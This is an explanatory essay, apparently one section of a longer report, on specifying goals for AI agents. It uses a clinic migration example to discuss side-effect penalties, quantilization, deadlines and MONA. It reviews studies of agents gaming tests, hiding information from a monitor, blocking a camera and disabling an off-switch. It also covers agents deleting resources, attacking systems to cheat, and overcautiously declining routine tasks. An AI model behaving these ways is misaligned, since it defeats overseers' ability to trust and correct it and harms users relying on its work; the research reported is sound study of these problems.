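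Some of the errors produce goals that are too easy to satisfy. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) gave six models 15 requirements from real software documents and collected 450 formulas. The models were right on the first try between 63% and 83% of the time, but 23 of the formulas could be true even when the system violated the requirement. For example, one requirement allowed operators to override a system manually except under two conditions. The models often wrote that an override was allowed if neither condition applied. The requirement was meant to forbid overrides when either condition applied, but that formula doesn't.

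The same mistake is easy to make with the clinic's goal. "Whenever the service runs on the new server, at least 95% of requests succeed" is true even if the agent never moves the service. A manager comparing the formula with the original sentence might well approve it.

### What the formula leaves open

Even a correct formula depends on its propositions, which the logic does not define. In *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation*, English, Walker and colleagues (2025) separately tested getting the logical structure right and matching each phrase to a condition in the robot's world. When they replaced the propositions with placeholders, the best translator got the structure right for every example in their three new sets. The matching was much harder. In a warehouse, where a system had to work out that "the long chair" meant an object listed as a bench, the best of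 the small models they tried matched all the phrases in a sentence only 13% of the time. With both parts combined, the best accuracy was between 46% and 60%. Newcomb and Ochoa likewise found that the formulas were often better than the wording of the propositions in them.

Better models will probably close much of that gap when there is a list of conditions to choose from. Often there isn't one, and people disagree about what it should contain. Ground, Kott and Budd (2016), in *Coalition-based Planning of Military Operations*, met this problem with CADET, a program that drafts army battle plans. Users could tell it that two attacks should start at the same time, but an attack might start when the unit sets off, when it enters the area or when it first engages the enemy. The developers had to choose a starting point for each type of task, and for *seize* they chose the first movement inside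 the area. They expected officers trained in another country's doctrine to choose differently.

"A booking request succeeds" is no clearer. It could mean that the server returned a confirmation, that the appointment appeared in the doctor's calendar, or that the patient saw the doctor. An agent could meet the 95% target under the first definition while booking patients for times when the clinic is closed.

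The functional goal is also hard to check because it concerns whether patients *can* book, while LTL and STL formulas apply to a single run of events, and a log of requests records only one run. If nobody tries to book between two and four in the morning, the log can't show whether anybody could have. Branching-time logics can state that a booking is possible at every moment, but checking this requires a model of everything the system might do, and the model may be wrong. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) shows a related limit of Markov rewards. They can't express some "modal" tasks, which concern what an agent could do as well as what it does.

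In practice, a monitor could instead test the ability directly by making a trial booking every ten minutes, day and night, and the formula could require 95% of these bookings to succeed. Somebody who knows the clinic would still have to decide what the trial patients ask for, including how many of them need an interpreter.

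## Does a time limit keep an agent from doing too much?

A time limit doesn't keep an agent from doing too much if it sets only a minimum duration. Suppose a commander orders a unit to keep an enemy radar off the air for six hours, and the unit blows it up. The radar stays off for the rest of the war, but analysts would report a success because US assessment rules count an effect as achieved if it meets or exceeds what the commander asked for.

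An agent overshoots when it meets a goal but does more than the goal required, with effects that last longer or are harder to reverse. Some doctrinal definitions exclude overshoot. In cyberspace doctrine, for example, disrupting a target means denying it temporarily, so permanent damage doesn't count as disruption. But an assessor who checked only whether the system was down between the start and stop times would miss the damage.

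### What limits excess in war

Armed forces limit overshoot mainly through rules that apply to every attack, not through the wording of each effect. Planners estimate the collateral damage before a strike, and strikes with higher estimates usually need approval from a more senior commander. Rules of engagement specify when forces may attack, whom they may attack, and with what. The proportionality rule in the law of armed conflict also forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage.

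These rules protect the people and property around a target more than the target itself. Proportionality does not stop a commander from destroying an isolated radar in the desert when jamming it would have been enough. Commanders usually refrain because bombs and crews are scarce and needed elsewhere. They may also want to use the target later, as when an army plans to advance over the bridge it is closing.

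A software agent has few of these limits unless somebody builds them in. Deleting a program can take less effort than pausing it, and often requires no approval. In *TheMCPCompany* (2025), which tested agents on tasks including running Microsoft's Azure cloud services, OpenAI's GPT-5 mistakenly deleted a virtual machine and could not undo the deletion. Agents in *ClawsBench* (2026), which simulates office work, shared entire Google Drive folders without checking their contents.

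### A difference of 0.029

While the clinic's records move to the new server, the old booking program must not write to the database for six hours. The agent could pause the program, but a scheduled job occasionally restarts it, so pausing works 97% of the time. Or it could delete the program and its settings, which works 99.9% of the time. If success earns a reward of 1 and failure earns 0, pausing is worth 0.97 on average and deleting is worth 0.999, so an agent that maximises its expected reward will delete the program.

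To change that choice, the developer has to charge the agent for doing something irreversible. With a charge of *c*, the agent prefers to pause only if

0.999 − *c* < 0.97

so *c* must be more than 0.029. A developer who considered the loss of an old program a minor nuisance, and set the charge at 0.02, would still lose the program.

The necessary penalty also depends on how reliably pausing works. If pausing worked only 90% of the time, the penalty would have to exceed 0.099, but at 99.5% anything above 0.004 would be enough. Making the pause more reliable can therefore help as much as raising the penalty. Deleting the program can also be the right choice. If a failed pause would corrupt every patient's record, the manager might accept losing an old program for another 2.9 percentage points of safety.

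### Adding an upper limit

The simplest remedy is to state a maximum as well as a minimum: "The old program cannot write to the database for at least six hours, and staff can have it running again within seven." Deleting the program would fail the second condition. Even if restarting a paused program works only 99% of the time, pausing meets both conditions about 96% of the time. The agent could still meet both by deleting the program if it first made a copy that staff could reinstall, but then nobody would lose anything.

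This protects only what the manager has thought to name. The agent could switch off the whole old server for six hours, including the clinic's telephone system, and have everything running again by the seventh hour. Upper limits on the level of an effect also take work to maintain. One attack might be enough to cut a depot's capacity by at least 50%, but keeping the cut between 50% and 60% requires measuring the depot's output and adjusting the attack as the enemy makes repairs.

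### Charging for side effects

Some researchers have tried penalizing the agent for any large change to its surroundings, so that designers don't have to list everything to protect. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) subtract a penalty from the agent's reward at every step. The penalty depends on the baseline state chosen for comparison and on a measure of how far the current state deviates from it.

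Their measure, relative reachability, is the average loss in the agent's ability to reach other states:

*d*(*s*; *s′*) = (1/*N*) × the sum over all states *x* of max(*R*(*s′*; *x*) − *R*(*s*; *x*), 0)

Here *s* is the current state, *s′* is the baseline and *N* is the number of possible states. *R*(*s*; *x*) measures how easily the agent can get from *s* to *x*, on a scale from 0 to 1. In the simplest version, it is 1 if the agent can reach *x* and 0 if it cannot.

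Suppose the clinic's computers have ten possible states, and the old program is running in four of them. After pausing the program, the agent can still reach all ten, so the deviation is 0. After deleting it, the agent can no longer reach those four, so the deviation is 0.4. The designer multiplies the deviation by a weight, β, to get the penalty. With a β of 0.1, the penalty for deleting the program is 0.04, which is enough to make the agent pause it instead. With a β of 0.05, the penalty is only 0.02, which is too small to do so.

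A cruder measure gives the agent the same maximum penalty whenever it cannot return to the baseline, whether it has broken one vase or a hundred. Krakovna and colleagues tested both measures in gridworlds, small simulated boards on which an agent moves one square at a time. In one, a box blocked the way to the goal. The agent could take the shortest route by pushing the box into a corner, where it would be stuck, or a slightly longer route by pushing it sideways. Even the sideways push was not strictly reversible, because the agent could push the box back but would end up on the other side of it. The cruder measure therefore penalized both routes equally, and the agent pushed the box into the corner, just as it did with no penalty. With relative reachability, it took the longer route.

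The choice of baseline caused other odd behaviour:

| Baseline | What the designer compares the current state with | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world when the agent began | The agent takes a sushi dish off a conveyor belt to stop a diner from eating it, because eating is irreversible |
| Inaction | The world if the agent had never acted | The agent earns its reward for taking a vase off a belt, then puts it back so that it breaks as it would have done anyway |
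| Stepwise inaction | The world if the agent had done nothing on its latest step | The penalty misses delayed effects unless the designer also simulates what happens next |

The problem in the vase example could also affect goals with a duration. Suppose an agent is rewarded for keeping bookings working for 72 hours and penalized for departing from an inaction baseline, meaning what would have happened if it had done nothing. In the 73rd hour, it could have a reason to dismantle the new server, because the server would not exist without the agent.

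Krakovna and colleagues found that the stepwise baseline avoided both the sushi problem and the vase problem. But their exact method compares every possible state with every other, which is impractical for anything much bigger than a gridworld.

### Preserving abilities

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, count abilities instead of states. In their method, attainable utility preservation, the designer gives the agent a set of extra goals that it is not supposed to pursue. The penalty for an action is the total change in how well the agent could pursue them:

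penalty(*s*, *a*) = the sum over all extra goals *i* of |*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, nothing)|

*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) is the most reward the agent could expect on extra goal *i* after taking action *a* in state *s*, and "nothing" means doing nothing for one step. The designer divides the penalty by the agent's total ability to pursue the extra goals if it does nothing, then multiplies the result by a weight, λ.

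This defines damage by what the agent could still do afterwards. A loss that matters only to other people doesn't count as damage unless it affects one of the extra goals.

Turner and colleagues generated the extra goals at random, so none of them described the side effects to avoid. In the gridworld with the box, as few as five goals were enough to keep the agent from pushing the box into the corner. A box stuck in a corner interferes with many goals, so a random handful will probably include some of them. The full version of the method, which could simulate future steps, achieved the best outcome in all five gridworlds. Relative reachability failed in two, but Turner and colleagues expected it to pass if it used the same baseline and penalized increases as well as decreases.

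The penalty covers gained abilities as well as lost ones because of cases like the gridworld with an off-switch, where the run ended early unless the agent disabled the switch within two steps. An agent that stays on can do more than one that is off, so a penalty only for lost abilities gave it no reason to leave the switch alone.

A simpler version that could not simulate the future also disabled the switch, even though it penalised increases. Suppose one extra goal earns a point for every step the agent stays on, and each later point is worth 0.4% less than the one before. Disabling the switch now is worth 1 ÷ 0.004, or 250 points. Doing nothing now is worth 249, because the agent could still disable the switch on the next step. The penalty for disabling it now is therefore 1 point. A penalty that compared staying on with being shut down would have been 250 points.

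Setting the weight λ too high stops the agent from doing its job. In these gridworlds, reaching the goal earned 1 point and ended the run, so the agent could do nothing afterward. The scaled penalty for finishing was therefore exactly λ, leaving a reward of 1 − λ, and the agent never finished when λ was above 1. Today's language-model agents can be too cautious even without such a penalty. In *ClawsBench*, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, running in an agent program called OpenClaw, reasoned itself out of acting on routine tasks in 6.8% of runs.

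*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) applied attainable utility preservation to SafeLife, a larger game in which small disturbances can spread unpredictably. The system avoided many side effects with a single extra goal, which it learned from random exploration. *Low impact agency* (2023), a review, shows that this method and relative reachability are two versions of the same general formula. They differ in which abilities they count and in whether they count gains as well as losses.

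### Where penalties go wrong

Both methods treat doing nothing as safe. In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021), Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans point out that an agent driving a car on a motorway will probably crash if it does nothing. Similarly, the clinic's website could fail if the agent that keeps it running stops work, and a penalty that compares the agent's actions with inaction would not count that failure.

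Undoing earlier actions is sometimes harmful, as with the vase, and sometimes desirable. An agent that opens the front door to go shopping should close it again before the wind knocks something over, but the stepwise baseline gives it no reason to. One proposed solution is to use the ordinary inaction baseline and keep rewarding the agent for as long as the task stays finished, so that it has no reason to put the vase back. Lindner and colleagues object that this gives the agent a new reason to prevent anyone from switching it off. A similar objection applies to functional goals with a duration if they reward the agent for every hour the function holds.

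Penalties also need a complete definition of an effect. *Seen Is Set in Stone* (2026) studies language-model agents in settings where reading something can permanently remove an option the agent needs later. Other recent tests of side effects focus on actions that change something, and treat an unnecessary read as a wasted step at worst.

Nobody has a reliable way to set λ in advance either. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adjust it as the agent works. Several weaker models score each action the agent is considering, and the penalty is the total difference between those scores and the ones they give to a safe default action. After each step the system changes λ by

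η × (loss − α)

where α is the rate of bad outcomes the developer will accept and η sets the size of the change. With η at 0.1 and α at 15%, one violation raises λ by 0.085 and each clean step lowers it by 0.015.

Overman and Bayati tried this on text adventure games in which people had labelled the harmful and dishonest choices. In one game, the 15% target cut the violation rate from 21.5% to 12.7%, and the agent's average reward stayed about the same (55.5, compared with 54.0). A 5% target lowered the rate to 6.2% but also lowered the reward to 39.5. In a separate programming test, the weaker models also held the rate of bad outcomes close to the target, though the agent solved fewer tasks. The method controls a long-run average, so it is poorly suited to rare disasters such as losing the only copy of the patient records, which a manager would not want to accept however low the rate.

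### Settling for less than the best

In the 0.029 example, the agent chose deletion because it had the highest chance of success. A satisficing agent accepts any option that is good enough. With a threshold of 95%, both pausing and deleting pass, and the rule gives no reason to prefer either. With a threshold of 98%, only deletion passes. Satisficing removes the pressure to delete the program for a small gain in the chance of success, but the threshold doesn't exclude drastic methods that are reliable enough to meet it.

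Quantilization limits how often an agent takes unusual actions. The designer starts with a distribution of actions that is trusted overall, such as the actions experienced administrators take in this situation. The agent ranks those actions by expected reward, keeps the best fraction *q*, and picks one at random in proportion to how common it is. No action is then more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was among the administrators.

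Suppose one administrator in 1,000 would delete the old program and the rest would pause it. With *q* at 10%, the agent deletes it 1% of the time, so the chance of at least one deletion over 100 similar jobs is about 63%. With *q* at 0.1%, the agent always deletes it, as a maximising agent would.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to picking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple in it. The pick is very likely safe even if nobody can identify the rotten one. But the paper also asks where a trusted distribution would come from. Administrators' habits are a poor guide to a task that no administrator has done. The designer also has to choose the cut-off. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) left open how a quantilizing agent might set its own.

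Quantilizing agents can also retain some general tendencies of maximising agents. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) includes quantilization among the decision rules it analyses. It argues that if changing an agent's objective can steer it towards many different outcomes, most objectives will lead it to keep more options open. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) objects on more practical grounds that making agents optimise less strongly would weaken their planning on everything they do and significantly reduce their performance.

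### Does a bounded task give an agent reason to stop?

A time limit seems to deal with excess more directly. If the agent gets no reward for what happens after the 72nd hour, it gains nothing by staying on or gathering resources for later. For this to work, the limit has to apply to the agent's horizon, not just to the goal's duration.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom doubted that finite goals would keep an AI from doing too much. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he imagined an AI that has to make exactly a million paperclips. It can never be completely certain that it has made a million, so it may keep counting them and acquire more computing power to check its own reasoning. If checking has no downside for the AI, even a tiny gain in certainty is a reason to continue.

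The clinic's goal partly avoids this objection. Once the 72 hours are over, further work can't change whether patients could book during them. An AI that has to make a million paperclips with no deadline, by contrast, can always make a few more to be surer of reaching its target. But if the clinic's agent is rewarded based on the manager's verdict or the log behind that verdict, it could still gain from influencing them.

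Bostrom's argument applies fully until the deadline, so the deadline doesn't limit the precautions an agent takes before then. Suppose each server has a 1% chance of failing during the 72 hours, independently of the others, and the service fails only if they all do. One server gives a 99% chance of success, two give 99.99% and three give 99.9999%. If there is no penalty for adding servers, the agent should keep adding them. It might also lock the other administrators out, because one of them could make a mistake. A penalty of 0.001 of the reward per server would stop it at two servers, because the second raises the chance of success by 0.0099 and the third by only 0.000099.

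An agent can also do damage by checking its work. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) tests agents that have correctly finished a task and are then falsely told that the work is wrong. The concern is that an agent may damage good work by "correcting" it, even after recognising the evidence that the work was right. An agent that keeps looking for reasons to doubt its own success could do the same damage without anyone telling it the work is wrong.

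### What happens near the deadline

An agent that ignores everything after a deadline also ignores the condition it leaves things in. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate this with an agent that can stay where it is for no reward or jump into a trap. It earns 1 point for jumping, but loses 1 point for every step it then spends in the trap. With a fixed number of steps, the best plan is to wait and jump on the last one. Agents could learn this only if they knew how much time was left.

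A short deadline can also make risky methods more attractive. In another example, a car is stuck in a slow queue. Staying in line has a 50% chance of moving it forward one place. Overtaking has an 80% chance but also a 10% chance of a crash, which ends the run. If the car is one place from the exit with one step left, overtaking is more likely to get it out. With ten steps left, staying in line gets it out 99.9% of the time, while always overtaking does so only about 89% of the time. Agents that knew the remaining time learned to adapt their choices to it.

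Pardo and colleagues saw similar behaviour in a simulated one-legged robot rewarded for moving forward. The robot was trained on runs of 300 steps, and it learned to hop efficiently and then throw itself forward at the end to gain a little more distance. They call this a "photo finish". The robot would have fallen over if the run had continued.

The clinic's agent could take similar shortcuts. If the server's log files will fill the disk after 80 hours, the agent has no reason to clear them. It might also skip backups that would only be useful next week. The service would work for the full 72 hours and fail eight hours later, which is short-horizon satisfaction on a longer timescale.

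For tasks that should continue indefinitely, Pardo and colleagues' remedy is to add an estimate of future value when a training run stops at its time limit. The agent's total then includes the rewards it earned during the run and the discounted value of the state it finished in. A robot trained this way on runs of 200 steps learned to hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours.

But that remedy gives up the advantage of a bounded task, because the agent's objective again extends beyond the time limit. An agent that cares about the value of its final state has a reason to finish with more resources and access than the task required. The manager could instead specify conditions for the handover, such as a recent backup, enough free disk space for a month and no leftover administrator accounts. These are end-state goals, and they suit a handover because the manager will need the system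 in a particular condition.

### Short steps and long-term judgement

The *Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* favours limiting how far ahead training optimises over limiting how strongly it does so. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, developed a method for this at Google DeepMind. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". With ordinary training, an agent can learn to do something now because it pays off twenty steps later. MONA trains the agent to choose the action that maximises only

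*r*(immediate) + *r*(approval)

The approval score is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be in the long run. The overseer gives this score without seeing what the action leads to, so the long-term planning has to make sense to them.

Farquhar and colleagues proved that an agent trained this way has an incentive to influence its present state, reward and approval, but not later ones. An ordinary agent also has an incentive to influence the later ones, until the end of the run. MONA therefore removes the incentive for hacks that need several steps, such as disabling a check now to exploit its absence later, but not the incentive to mislead the overseer about the present step.

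The MONA paper compared MONA with ordinary training in three settings. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. It earned one reward for correct tests and another for passing them. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but very simple tests, which made the second reward easy to get. The agent trained with MONA earned less measured reward but wrote better programs, as judged by a separate set of tests. Both agents were scored by the same rules during training, so the difference came from how far ahead training counted rewards.

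In the second setting, a model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided whether to approve the loan from the rewritten text alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer and the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. The ordinary agent learned to hide nationality in the tone of the rewritten text. It described a Welsh applicant's finances favourably and an English applicant's identical finances more doubtfully. A monitor that checked for mentions of nationality almost never caught this. MONA's agent did about as well as possible without using nationality, and changing the applicant's nationality did not affect its decisions.

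The third was a gridworld in which the agent had to push one box into a hole, and a camera ended the run when it detected a box going in. Agents that looked far enough ahead pushed one box in front of the camera, blocking its view, and then put both in the hole. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) re-examined results in which ordinary training led to this trick in 91.5% of runs, while MONA led to it in none and produced the intended behaviour in 99.9%.

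The protection depends on keeping outcomes out of the approval score. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues based approval on the decisions that a fixed copy of the model made from each summary. The agent again learned to signal nationality through its tone, because this changed the copy's decisions. Letting the agent optimise over more steps also made the camera trick more likely, though it improved performance when the approval scores were unreliable.

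Approval scores in the gridworld came from a nearly ideal source, which real overseers could not match. Heath replaced them with scores from a model trained to predict good and bad behaviour. The best agent trained on these scores never used the trick, but did the intended task only 11.9% of the time. It was trained for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million earlier, so it may not have learned the task yet.

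MONA reduces performance even with good overseers, because the agent will not learn a strategy whose value nobody can see in advance. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025, which posed limited risks, and preferred better monitoring. Agents have become much more capable since then.

For the clinic, MONA would separate how long the goal lasts from how far ahead the agent is trained to plan. Training could reward each step according to an overseer's judgement of whether it would help keep bookings working for 72 hours, or for a year. Training would give the agent no incentive to lock out other administrators as insurance, unless the overseer thought that was a good idea. But deleting the old program takes only one step, so MONA would prevent it only if the overseer realised that staff might want the program back and scored the deletion below a pause.

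## Do instruction-following agents fail in the same ways?

A language-model agent gets its goal in words. The clinic's manager can ask it to move the records and keep bookings working, and the agent will usually understand the request. But developers still train models with rewards for passing tests, and users often rely on tests to check the work. So an agent can understand a request and still aim to pass the tests instead of doing what was asked.

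### How often agents game their tests

In 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's o3 for three weeks before its release. METR found that the model gamed the scoring in about 1–2% of test cases, The Decoder reported. But in *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results*, a one-week course project, o3 cheated in all ten runs of a single task, which was to optimise a training program.

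METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) concludes that models knew their users would not want this behaviour and did it anyway. METR based this on the reasoning that models write out before they act, which is good evidence of what a model had noticed but may leave out why it acted as it did. The cases are also hard to count. METR had begun using language models to look for cheating but had no reliable examples to test these monitors on, so it built *MALT* (2025), a collection of agent transcripts that people had reviewed and labelled, including many honest ones.

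Newer models still cheat, but at very different rates. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), these ranged from 0% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The two Claude models also completed more than 86% of the tasks, so they did not avoid cheating by giving up. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) reports that nearly every coding model tested tried to game the reward, even though the researchers had hardened the environment against it. Some models continued after identifying the environment as a benchmark.

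When an agent cheats often, its test result can depend heavily on how cheating is scored. METR (2026) detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had run in the same agent software. METR was estimating the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. The estimate was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success, according to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*.

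Researchers disagree about whether more capable models cheat more. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, finds mixed results on how often they cheat, but finds that they cheat in more sophisticated ways. In July 2026, OpenAI models attacked the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on tests they had been given. Specifying a goal by function leaves the method open, so it would not have ruled out that attack.

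### Tests that contradict the task

It is often hard to tell whether an agent has cheated or has found an unusual but acceptable solution. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, avoided this problem by making tasks that no honest agent could pass. They took programming tasks from two existing benchmarks and changed the tests to contradict the written description. For example, a task might ask for a program that recognises prime numbers, while one of its tests requires the program to reject 7. They instructed agents to follow the description when it conflicted with the tests, and not to modify the tests, so any agent that passed must have disobeyed.

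On tasks adapted from SWE-bench, which uses real bugs in large software projects, GPT-5 cheated 76% of the time when one expected answer in the tests was wrong. When the tests contradicted each other, GPT-5 cheated 54% of the time, Claude Opus 4.1 50% and o3 49%. On small, self-contained problems with one wrong expected answer, GPT-5 cheated only 2.9% of the time.

These rates are for stuck agents and don't measure how often the same models cheat on tasks they can do. But real tests contain mistakes too, and users want to hear about them. An agent that makes a faulty test pass satisfies the goal literally but hides the mistake.

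Zhong and colleagues almost eliminated successful cheating by hiding the tests, but the agents then did worse on the original, solvable tasks. Letting agents read but not change the tests restored their performance and stopped some of the cheating. Allowing several submissions, with feedback on the failures, raised the average cheating rate on the contradictory SWE-bench tasks from 33% to 38%. It also raised honest performance on the original tasks from 80% to 83%, so developers have a reason to keep the feedback.

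### Cheating that spreads

Agents increasingly work in teams and read each other's code. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, using small problems from *ImpossibleBench* that each had one faulty test. The instructions always forbade cheating and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. Most experiments used Luna, a version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

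7% of the Luna agents cheated when working alone. In teams of 4 or 16, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen any teammate's work. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team instructions saying that code passing the visible tests would be labelled "accepted". When lone agents received that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated. When team agents had an empty record of earlier work and didn't receive the sentence, 4 of 68 cheated.

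In later rounds, 94% of agents that had seen a teammate's accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those that had seen only honest work. The agents wrote their own versions of the cheat instead of copying the code exactly. Rejecting cheats gave limited protection. When an AI reviewer judged the submissions, it approved 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record cheated too.

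Two explanations are plausible, and both may be right. Agents may take the word "accepted" as permission, which would explain why they copied the same cheat much more often when it was labeled "accepted" than "rejected". Stuck agents can also learn a working method from the record, which would explain why many copied rejected cheats.

Cheating spread through larger groups too. In networks of 256 agents, where each could see the work of six neighbours, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Warnings from honest agents kept the cheating rate after three rounds to 12%, compared with 30% without them. When the networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. But when agents working alone continued to a new problem in the same conversation, 70% of those that had earlier seen a cheat accepted cheated again, compared with 32% of those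 that had not.

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in these experiments, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But Vaid tested only one Anthropic model, and cites another study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. The experiments covered only programming problems with a single faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them.

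In a team of agents, one bad check can therefore do more damage than one bad result. Vaid recommends labelling work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests. In the clinic, that would mean waiting until the receptionist's trial bookings work before telling other agents that the first agent's migration succeeded.

### How benchmarks grade an end state

Many benchmarks judge an agent by the condition in which it leaves a computer. In *τ-bench* (2024), an agent works for an airline or a shop. It talks to a customer, played by another language model, and uses tools to read and change a database. The score at the end is

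*r* = *r*(action) × *r*(output)

where each part is either 0 or 1. The first part is 1 only if the final database is identical to the one correct version that the benchmark's designers specified. The second is 1 only if the agent's messages to the customer contained all the necessary information.

This is an end-state goal in its strictest form. If its tools allowed, an agent could cancel the wrong passenger's booking and restore it a minute later without losing any points. The benchmark also needs tasks with only one correct outcome. If a patient asked the clinic for any morning next week, five different final databases might be correct, and an exact comparison with one of them would fail an agent that chose another day.

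Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found that an agent that returned only empty responses passed 38% of the airline tasks, while an agent based on GPT-4o passed 35%. Some tasks included requests that the agent should refuse, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. A correct refusal leaves the database unchanged, so an agent that does nothing also leaves it in the correct state.

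A functional version of the goal would be that customers can change the tickets they are entitled to change, and no others. To test this, the designers could pair each forbidden request with a similar permitted one and give credit only if the agent handled both correctly, so an agent that did nothing would score zero.

SWE-bench uses software tests instead of a database. The agent gets a description of a real problem in an open-source project and writes a patch, which is a set of changes to the code. It succeeds if the patched program passes the tests. People had checked the tests in SWE-bench Verified by hand, but earlier research cited by Zhu and colleagues found that incorrect patches could still pass on 5.2% of the tasks, which made 24% of the top 50 places in its ranking wrong. According to *Passing tests are not enough* (Baker, 2026), OpenAI argued in February 2026 that the benchmark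 no longer measured progress at the frontier, because its tests had problems and models may have seen the answers in training (contamination).

Zhu and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks in detail. In seven, a positive result did not reliably mean that the agent had completed the task. In seven, an agent could succeed without the ability that the benchmark was meant to measure, or fail despite having it. Several of the faults came from checking a recorded condition instead of what it was supposed to show:

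- CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark, counted one kind of attack as successful if a certain command appeared in the database's log, whether or not the command had run. This inflated scores by 32.5%.
- OSWorld, which tests agents on ordinary computer tasks, looked for particular elements in the code of live web pages. After the sites changed their layout, 13 of 46 browser tasks no longer worked properly, and the score of one leading agent was 28 percentage points too low.

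The OSWorld case shows that end-state checks can also mark honest agents as having failed. A redesign may make a website's code look completely different while visitors can still do everything they could before.

Zhu and colleagues recommend that designers accept every end state a correct solution could produce, and also check parts of the system the agent should have left alone. Some benchmarks already test more than the intended result. According to a comparison in *When Interfaces Speak* (2026), AppWorld tests for unintended changes, and ToolSandbox sets milestones and lists events that must not happen. These checks can catch overshoot and forbidden methods, but they do not measure how long the result lasts.

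### Tests closer to real use

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) had agents build 30 pieces of software, from a small program that reads data files to an operating-system kernel. The agents could see and run tests of each feature separately. Hidden tests combined the same features as a real user might. For a database program, for instance, one visible test might join two tables and another might group the results, while a hidden test would do both in a single query. The hidden tests added no new requirements, so a program that met the written specification would pass them.

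Zhao and colleagues measured the difference:

gap = visible pass rate − hidden pass rate

All the models passed nearly all the visible tests, so a developer who saw only those results would have thought them about equally good. Their scores on the hidden tests varied widely, and weaker models generally did worse. Even Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, scored roughly 43 to 48 percentage points lower on the hidden tests than on the visible ones.

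The gap also grew with program size. The worst gap was 21 points for programs that needed fewer than 10,000 lines of code and 100 points for those that needed more than 25,000. A 100-point gap means a program passed every visible test and no hidden one. The 90th-percentile gap rose by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in size, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation. Giving agents more rounds to improve their code did not reliably close the gap, and sometimes widened it.

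Zhao and colleagues call this gap reward hacking, but an agent can produce it without gaming the tests. Some agents clearly did game them, including one whose "compiler" had memorised the test inputs. Others built features that worked alone but did not share information properly. An honest agent that lacked the skill to connect those features would have produced the same gap, and the better results of stronger models also fit that explanation.

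Human reviewers apply a broader test than automated tests do. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four open-source maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written patches without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. About half of the patches that passed the automated tests would not have been accepted into the project, even after METR adjusted for reviewers' inconsistency. The adjustment was needed because the same reviewers accepted only 68% of the human-written patches that their projects had already merged.

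After this adjustment, models scored an average of 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the automated tests. They also seemed to be improving more slowly by the maintainers' standard, but that result was weak and disappeared when METR included only models that were state of the art when released. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the gap may have changed since.

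Some patches failed to fix the problem or broke other code. Others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. An earlier comparison, METR's *Research Update* (2025), also counted missing documentation and inadequate tests as reasons code was not ready to use. These faults may do no harm at first, but they matter because somebody will have to understand and change the code later.

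A maintainer's decision is therefore partly a forecast, like an analyst's estimate of how long a generator will stay out of action. Neither METR nor Zhao and colleagues deployed the software and tracked whether it kept working through months of use and changes. Their results show that agents often achieve an end state without fulfilling the wider function, but provide only indirect evidence about duration.

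### Why the agent failed

The same bad result can have different causes, and better wording cannot cure all of them.

**The instruction left something out.** METR's agents had one attempt at each patch and no reviewer to tell them about the project's standards. METR expects that better prompts and feedback would solve many of the code-quality problems. A functional goal such as "Another developer can add a related feature without rewriting this code" could help, because it covers many separate rules about style and structure, including some the user would forget to list. The missing information may also be something only the user knows. *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025) explains that the simulated customer in *τ-bench* may reveal what it wants a little at a time. The agent therefore has to ask.

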